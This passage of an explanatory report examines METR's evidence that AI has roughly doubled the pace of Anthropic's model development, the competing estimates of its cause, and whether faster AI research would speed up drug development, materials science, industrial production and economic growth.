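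When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. A slow earlier rate would make the speed-up look larger. If a fair estimate of that rate were 20% higher, the speed-up of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

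Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so the data include systems that the public never saw. With released models alone, as Mowshowitz points out, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models weaken that argument, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders cannot test these models, and METR relied on Anthropic's records without trying the models itself.

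Most of the METR team judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marking scheme can check the answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody has shown that the models' judgement in open-ended work is improving twice as fast as before.

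### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, a 100% increase, it would be progressing about 20% faster than before without AI.

The evidence for AI's role is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI had contributed and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI.

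People still direct the research when AI helps in this way. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

The poll figure of 12 comes from the same assessment. Staff voted by clicking emoji in the messaging program Slack, and METR gave the results little weight.

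### Why Anthropic watches for a factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for when greater risks call for stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to a summary by Ajeya Cotra of METR, the company reaches this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

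Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. The private version of the report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

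The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the errors in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic later told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its public wording in August therefore made AI's effect sound smaller than its private estimate did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a sales pitch.

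The doubling also surprised some well-informed outsiders. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since the laboratories had been warning of something similar for months.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

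Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, because a table showing which methods had saved the most computing power would be valuable to a competitor. But outsiders would also need the redacted material to decide whether AI caused the speed-up and whether it will continue. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

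Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The redactions are therefore no reason to assume that the evidence proves an intelligence explosion.

Some of the arrangements could have affected METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Earlier reviews had similar limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report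 relied heavily on tests, monitoring and a survey that it had not published.

### Are Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In this argument, effective compute grows through larger training runs and better methods. Training compute did not grow any faster, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If larger training runs used to provide a third of progress and better methods two-thirds, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If each used to provide half, methods must improve three times as fast.

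Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI doesn't increase the supply of chips. Research speed then rises with the square root of how fast researchers work, so for research to go 2.5 times as fast, researchers must work about 6 (2.5²) times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times for research speed, which requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

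Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, growth in staff and chips made up for this. At twice the pace, Anthropic uses up the easy ideas twice as fast but cannot hire twice as fast, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost just to hold the new rate. Cotra thinks that after several months the boost may have reached about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

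The estimate is very sensitive to the speed-up it starts from. The table repeats the first two steps for different speed-ups, assuming that methods previously provided two-thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Speed-up in AI progress | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 2.35 | 5.5 |
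| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

METR would not have been surprised by any value in the table's range, so the implied speed-up of researchers could be anywhere from 2 to 16 times, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit Kwa's estimate of about 2.5.

Cotra points out that 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported. This similarity adds little support, because METR itself considered the polls very weak evidence. The two numbers also measure different things, and speeding up individual tasks does not necessarily speed up everything a researcher does.

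### How much comes from extra chips?

Cotra's argument assumes that computing power for experiments stays on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks a sensible company would not keep to that trend. If AI lets researchers set up many more experiments, each extra chip for running them becomes more valuable, so the company should buy more chips or move some from other uses.

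In Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also uses K times as much research compute, research becomes K times as fast. The formula attributes 55% of that speedup to labour and 45% to compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that Tadepalli splits this 80% in the same proportions, so that 44% of the acceleration comes from AI and 36% from extra research compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

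The same reasoning lowers Cotra's estimate. Researchers would have to work about six times as fast to make research 2.5 times as fast with no extra chips, but only 2.5 times as fast if research compute also rose to 2.5 times its old trend.

METR's findings do not contradict this. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. It also foresaw no serious shortage of computing power for experiments in the coming year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can obtain more when it needs it. According to Barlark, one researcher told METR that the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

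But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of how the company used its chips. Those chips could explain why progress sped up only if research compute grew faster than before. Steady growth in Anthropic's spending on computing power, however fast, would not explain it.

Additional chips may also have become harder to get. Tadepalli's main calculation assumes that each one costs about the same as the last, but Anthropic would have to find new suppliers or take chips from paying customers. If each doubling of computing power raised the cost of adding more about 2.5-fold, the company would buy less and AI's share would return to 80%. Tadepalli replies that if researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other, as the interviews suggest, the share would stay below 75% even if costs rose much faster than that. He also doubts that Anthropic was simply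 slow to move chips, because that explanation requires the company to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers so productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the result. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what happens next, because a better model can make every researcher faster as soon as the company starts using it, while doubling research compute again requires more chips.

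### A single speed-up or a compounding one?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding means that each gain makes the next one come sooner. Whether this happens matters more than the measured doubling, because a better tool can double the pace once, after which progress continues steadily at the new rate.

The table shows the pace of progress in three possible futures, as a multiple of the normal pace in October 2025. In all three, the pace doubles by October 2026. In the first, it then stays the same. In the second, it keeps doubling every year. In the third, each equal gain in ability multiplies the pace by the same factor, which produces hyperbolic growth. The third column of figures is a simple illustration of how compounding could lead to runaway growth within a year, not Cotra's own model.

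| Date | One speed-up | Pace doubles yearly | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |
| October 2027 | 2 | 4 | no finite value |

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. It cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second period, so it is consistent with any of the three columns.

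A doubling is also compatible with Naam's earlier finding that the feedback from AI was too weak to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a feedback loop with just over half the strength needed to sustain itself eventually makes software progress 2.3 times as fast. If software provides two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 1.9 times as fast, the same as METR's estimate. Progress would then stop accelerating.

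The trends in Anthropic's other data conflict. Code per person reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, so its growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold per quarter. This looks more like a tool spreading through a company than an accelerating process, although lines of code probably don't track research closely. The speed-ups staff reported rose from 2 to 4 to 12 times in eleven months, doubling about every four months, but these figures came from different groups answering different questions.

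The researchers' descriptions of their work to METR seem more informative. If writing code no longer holds them back, a model that codes twice as well will not help them much more, and the next large gain has to come from better ideas or more chips. AI does worst on tests of choosing what to try, so the current speed-up could level off until models improve at that. If the "signs of life" lead to models that choose good experiments by themselves, the limit on ideas would weaken too, and compounding would become much more likely.

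*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early end to the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the absence of an obvious bottleneck is not evidence that the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway progress.

### What data would tell them apart

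The simplest evidence would be the rate of progress in each half-year, measured on tests that the models have not mastered. By April 2027, the first and third columns of the table would differ by a factor of two, which should be detectable even with large errors. The first and second columns would be much harder to tell apart, because the difference between 2 and 2.8 is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurement after a full year.

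Benchmark scores alone would not identify the cause. A laboratory could test for it more directly by giving some teams last year's model for a few weeks while others used the newest, then comparing how many useful results each group produced. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether the newest model's advantage over last year's was growing or shrinking. The trials would be expensive, and researchers would probably resent losing their best tools, as METR's volunteers did, but a company, unlike METR, can require its researchers to take part.

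Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies track how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Regular figures on computing power could help test Tadepalli's explanation, provided they separate experiments from final training runs and from serving customers. The share of research done by AI would help show when research becomes fully automated. It would not show whether each new model speeds up the development of the next, because the share could rise to 90% while harder problems kept progress at the same rate.

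The feedback equation also requires knowing how much computing power it takes each year to train a model of fixed ability, and how much research effort went into reducing that amount. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Anthropic could release them after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could compare the same measurements from one model to the next, which METR could not do in eleven weeks.

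## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of science and technology?

The doubling that METR found at Anthropic concerns software, which a laboratory can change and test within a day. But drugs have to be tested on people and factories have to be built, however intelligent the designer is. The developers' third claim is that fields such as drug development and manufacturing will speed up anyway. The claim's best defenders accept that these delays are real, so the dispute is about how long they last and how far researchers can work around them.

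### Amodei's compressed century

The most detailed version of this prediction from a developer is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. This AI, his "country of geniuses", would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and could run laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do.

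Amodei does not expect such a system to solve everything in days. He points out that an air force gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes, and he lists five things that could similarly limit what intelligence can achieve. Research can only go as fast as the physical world allows, because greater intelligence does not make cells or animals grow faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too complex to predict. People impose limits through laws, habits and the refusal to harm patients. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

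Some systems are so complex that almost no amount of intelligence could predict them far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more and better researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people keep making them and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of these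 discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

Hindsight probably makes such delays look easier to avoid than they were. Nobody in 1990 knew which of the many oddities of bacteria would matter, and AI has not yet shown much skill at picking important questions. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

Some of his specific predictions need more than a tenfold speed-up. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts us on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100 years. The 95% reduction he considers possible would take about 148 years.

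### Why a fixed delay matters

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both are roughly a hundredfold speed-up. He reasons that experiments take a minimum amount of time. Researchers can run more of them side by side, but they still have to wait for the first results.

Suppose that, once powerful AI arrives, ten times as many successful drugs enter development each year, and each takes a fixed time to reach patients. Patients get new drugs at the old rate until the first of these drugs reach them. The table shows how many new treatments patients would have received, measured in years' worth at the old rate.

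| Time from idea to patient | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 | 100 |
| 1 year | 41 | 91 |
| 4 years | 14 | 64 |
| 7 years | 5 | 37 |

Half a century of new treatments could arrive within ten years if the delay is under about five and a half years, but within five years only if there is no delay. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes no drug has to wait for the results of another.

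### Drug development, stage by stage

The most important number is therefore how long a drug would take to reach patients if AI did all the thinking. AI can shorten part of every stage, but most stages also include a step that depends on living things or institutions.

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What AI cannot easily shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on | Searching papers and genetic data | Experiments to confirm that the target matters in the disease |
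| Designing the drug | Most of the work | Making the molecule and testing it |
| Tests on cells and animals | Planning and analysis | Growing cells (days or weeks) and watching animals (months or more) |
| Phase 1, a safety trial in a small group | Weeding out bad candidates beforehand | Watching how people react to the drug |
| Phase 2, the first real test of whether it works | Choosing doses and suitable patients | Waiting for the disease to respond |
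| Phase 3, a large trial to confirm the result | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis | Treating and following every patient |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the application | The regulator's rules and decisions |

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows why the last two stages are hard to shorten. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed it, announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) that the trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks while doctors measure how fast their lung capacity declines.

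Even if all 320 patients had started on the first day, the trial could not have finished before September 2027. Recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting approval will take more time, though AI could help with these steps. If the whole process took three to four years, for example, and AI eliminated all of that time except the year of treatment, this part of development would be only three to four times as fast, well short of tenfold.

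Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster. They approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks a good drug could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

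The vaccines are a better guide to infections than to slow diseases. In a pandemic, many unvaccinated people fall ill within weeks, so a trial soon shows whether a vaccine works. Lung scarring gets worse over months and years, and a trial cannot show that a drug slows the decline until patients on the placebo have declined. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test. Amodei, who thinks AI could help double the human lifespan, says researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to avoid waiting decades for results. But researchers would first have to show that the markers predict how long people live.

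Rules and institutions may also change more slowly than Amodei hopes. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of his essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human failings and existing laws as more restrictive than Amodei does.

### Do AI-designed drugs work better?

AI-designed drugs do well in the first human trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of them succeed in Phase 1. ProMarket, citing a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules, puts the historical rate at about half. In Phase 2, however, the success rate of AI-designed drugs falls to around 40%, which ProMarket describes as ordinary for the industry.

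This pattern suggests that AI is good at designing safe molecules but not yet much better than people at knowing which biological target will help patients. If the success rate in Phase 1 rises from 50% to 85% and nothing else changes, 1.7 times as many candidates will reach approval. Boston Consulting Group judges the overall effect to be positive but modest.

The figures for Phase 2 are very uncertain. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same 40% success rate, from the data company PitchBook, but compares it with an industry average of 29%, which would make AI-designed drugs noticeably more likely to succeed. PitchBook warned that AI-focused companies had completed only 10 trials. If the 40% means four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

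IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. Their success rate in Phase 2 will be the best early test of Amodei's forecast. A higher success rate would also ease the shortage of patients. Testing ten times as many candidates for lung scarring in trials like rentosertib's would take 3,200 patients, unless AI can predict which candidates are likely to fail.

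### A century in a decade

In a similar forecast for technology as a whole, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century from 1925 had passed at that speed, people would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929.

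MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running AI of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI research effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. By either measure, once AI does as much research as people do, most of the growth in total research effort will come from AI.

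They calculate how much research a century of progress requires using the feedback equation that economists apply to AI software, but with figures for the American economy. They set λ, a measure of how well researchers work in parallel, at 0.75, and β, a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

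For technology to improve ten times as fast for a decade, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. It must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, because ideas get harder to find. After ten years, it would be about 600 times its original level.

Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. Research effort in that scenario grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, about ten-million-fold in total, and produces more than 300 years of progress. The conclusion therefore does not depend on AI continuing to grow at its present rate.

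The answer depends much more on how far thinking can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for laboratories and equipment with a formula that weights thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%. This raises the required increase in thinking from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold, and they use 10,000-fold to be cautious. But their formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Researchers disagree about the same assumption when they debate whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion in AI software.

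If thinking is a poorer substitute for physical work, extra thinking can speed up progress only up to a limit. With the same weights and a fixed stock of laboratories, unlimited thinking would be equivalent to only a 3.3-fold increase in total research effort at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 17-fold increase at 0.7, and about a 360-fold increase at 0.83. A century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase, so the world would need many more laboratories as well as more researchers.

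MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In it, the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because some experiments have to wait for others. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, only slightly above the tenfold they need. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this model, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

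MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average. The world could have a century of progress without any in medicine if mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments advanced far enough. This makes their forecast easier to defend but less attractive, since most people would rather have a century of medical progress. They expect drug development to be one of the slower fields, whereas biology is Amodei's main example of a fast one.

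The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether more research means more progress. He notes that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models tend to have the same ideas. That would lower λ in the equation. If λ were 0.25, making progress ten times as fast would take an initial 10,000-fold jump in research effort instead of a 21-fold one. A million copies of one model might duplicate a lot of work unless developers found ways to make their ideas more varied.

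### Could researchers get round the bottlenecks?

Simulation has already replaced laboratory work in at least one important area. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match one year of AlphaFold's output.

But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and few areas of biology have such a good record. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell a researcher whether blocking that protein will help a patient, which is what Phase 2 trials test. Amodei hopes AI will produce simulations, or better cell and animal tests, that predict how people will respond to a drug. If it does, more drugs should succeed in Phase 2, but there are too few results so far to show an improvement.

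AI could also learn more from each experiment by planning it better, and could reanalyse old data. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments. Today's AI agents are not good at planning experiments. When researchers gave them open-ended questions in machine learning, the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, badly chosen tests.

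Even with perfect planning, an experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of possible explanations, so picking one out of a million takes at least 20 experiments. If each takes a month and depends on the last, the search takes 20 months. An instrument that measures thousands of things at once can make the same search much faster. This is a good reason for Amodei to emphasize new tools so much, but someone has to invent and build them first.

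Running experiments in parallel works well when they are independent and the laboratory has enough equipment. Automated laboratories would help, since robots can work 168 hours a week while a person works about 40. That alone would provide only about four times as many working hours, and cells used in experiments would grow no faster, so most of the gain would have to come from building many more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct people in this work at first, with robots taking over later.

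### New materials

Materials science should be easier to speed up than medicine. Software can suggest new compounds and calculate some of their properties, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list materials science among the fields where simulation could often replace experiments. Testing a new alloy or battery material requires no human volunteers, so a laboratory can test hundreds of samples at once and discard the failures.

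The later steps are slower. Somebody has to make the material, find out whether it lasts, and work out how to produce it cheaply in bulk. A battery meant to last ten years has to survive tests that imitate ten years of use. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or constant charging, but then they have to show that the results predict normal wear. Amodei lists materials science alongside biology among the fields where the speed of physical processes limits progress.

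### The industrial explosion

If laboratories and equipment limit progress, robots could build more of them. Forethought calls a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth an "industrial explosion", which would begin once machines could build more machines without human labour. Today, a company that doubles its machinery also needs more people to operate it. If robots could do that work, the company could build more robots instead of hiring more people.

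Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced human workers. He starts with 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He finds that physical production would double about once a year if all spare output went into further growth.

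Growth in Binder's calculation is much faster than today's mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have little reason to build more factories without workers to staff them. The calculation uses only existing production methods, so it requires no scientific breakthroughs, but it does require AI and robots that can do every job in the industries involved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simpler example. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth later on.

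| Scenario | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories copy themselves in two years, three-quarters of them at a time | about 2.5 years |
| Binder: all spare output goes into growth | about 1 year |
| Binder: the same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Binder: half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Binder: no fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Davidson and MacAskill: the fastest case they discuss | about a week |

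Doubling within weeks would need technology that does not exist. Davidson and MacAskill describe a sequence from AI directing human workers, to machines that copy themselves, to manufacturing that places individual atoms. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite living things as evidence that very fast copying is possible, but bacteria can copy themselves quickly without having to produce steel, motors and computer chips. The estimates of yearly doubling are much better supported because they start from what real factories use.

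### How quickly could robots multiply?

How fast a fully automated economy would grow is a separate question from how long it would take to build one. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

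Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, powerful movement. Today's output of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses.

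According to the study, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot working almost non-stop could cover the hours of about five employees. Ten million robots would then do the work of 50 million people, a small share of the billions who do physical work. If the number of robots doubled every year from there, it would reach a billion in almost seven years.

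The estimate may be too low, because it assumes people run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build other robots. The robots could also be very profitable. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But he too expects a slow start. In his model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two.

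A single industry can grow even faster than Binder's automated economy. During the Second World War, American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, which means doubling about every eight months. But the government achieved this by diverting workers, factories and materials from other uses, which an entire economy cannot do. Producing synthetic rubber almost from scratch took the United States four years, even with massive government funding.

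### Does rapid change need an intelligence explosion?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the debate about AI focuses too much on runaway self-improvement. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that AI could change the world rapidly without it.

The forecasts for other technology support him. Binder assumes neither self-improving AI nor any new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of 300 years of progress in a decade on a scenario with no feedback loop in software. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will limit how much difference this makes. All three forecasts require very large numbers of AIs that can do the work of skilled people, but the AIs don't have to be vastly more intelligent than those people.

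An intelligence explosion might not transform the physical world quickly. A superintelligent AI that designed a perfect drug for lung scarring would still have to convince regulators that the drug was safe, and one that designed a better robot would still need factories to make it. Evidence that AI research is accelerating is therefore little help in predicting when patients will get new treatments.

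If Smith is right, the timing depends less on how intelligent AI becomes than on how soon companies, hospitals and governments start using capable AI. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Binder expects AI to spread faster because it would behave more like a newly arrived skilled worker than a new machine. He also argues that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the explosion will never happen, but a delay of even five years would make a forecast of transformation "within years" wrong.

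## Would the economy grow explosively?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all expect AI to transform the economy within years. Economists often test that idea by asking whether AI could cause explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that grows by 30% a year takes less than three. Explosive growth is a demanding test, because AI could transform the economy without reaching that rate, for example by replacing millions of workers.

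### Output that buys more workers

For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about farming, so growth slowly accelerated. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore this feedback loop. If machines can do workers' jobs, companies can spend their profits on more machines, which can produce more goods and more ideas.

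This loop makes growth hyperbolic if two numbers, r and d, add up to more than 1. The first, r, is the returns to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 0.32 for the American economy. The second, d, is defined so that a country's output rises by a factor of 2^d if it doubles everything money can buy but has no new ideas.

Today d is about 0.3, because money can buy more machines but not more people. Doubling all machines and all research spending would raise output by a factor of 2^0.62, or about 1.5. Since output rises by less than the inputs, each round of reinvestment adds less growth than the last. If money could also buy workers, d would be about 1, and doubling the inputs would raise output 2.5-fold, more than enough to pay for the next doubling. Growth would then accelerate even though ideas get harder to find.

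Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that a singularity was possible if AI fully automated both production and research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a further feedback loop, in which some of the extra output from AI pays for computing power to train better AI.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas, if artificial workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that much computing power would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a country that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the price is $150,000 and the country would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices strengthen the argument,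 but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

Land and energy would eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow at least a hundredfold first, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, so someone could accept their argument and still doubt that any of this will happen within years.

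### When half the work becomes free

The runaway loop depends on machines being able to do essentially all the work. Suppose they can do only half of it. A firm spends an hour designing each kitchen and an hour fitting it, so with 100 hours of labour it completes 50 kitchens. If AI then does all the design, the firm completes 100 kitchens if all the designers can switch to fitting, but still only 50 if none of them can.

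Fitting used to be half the cost of a kitchen and is now all of it, so better design software cannot raise output any further. Economists call tasks like fitting weak links. Over time they produce Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

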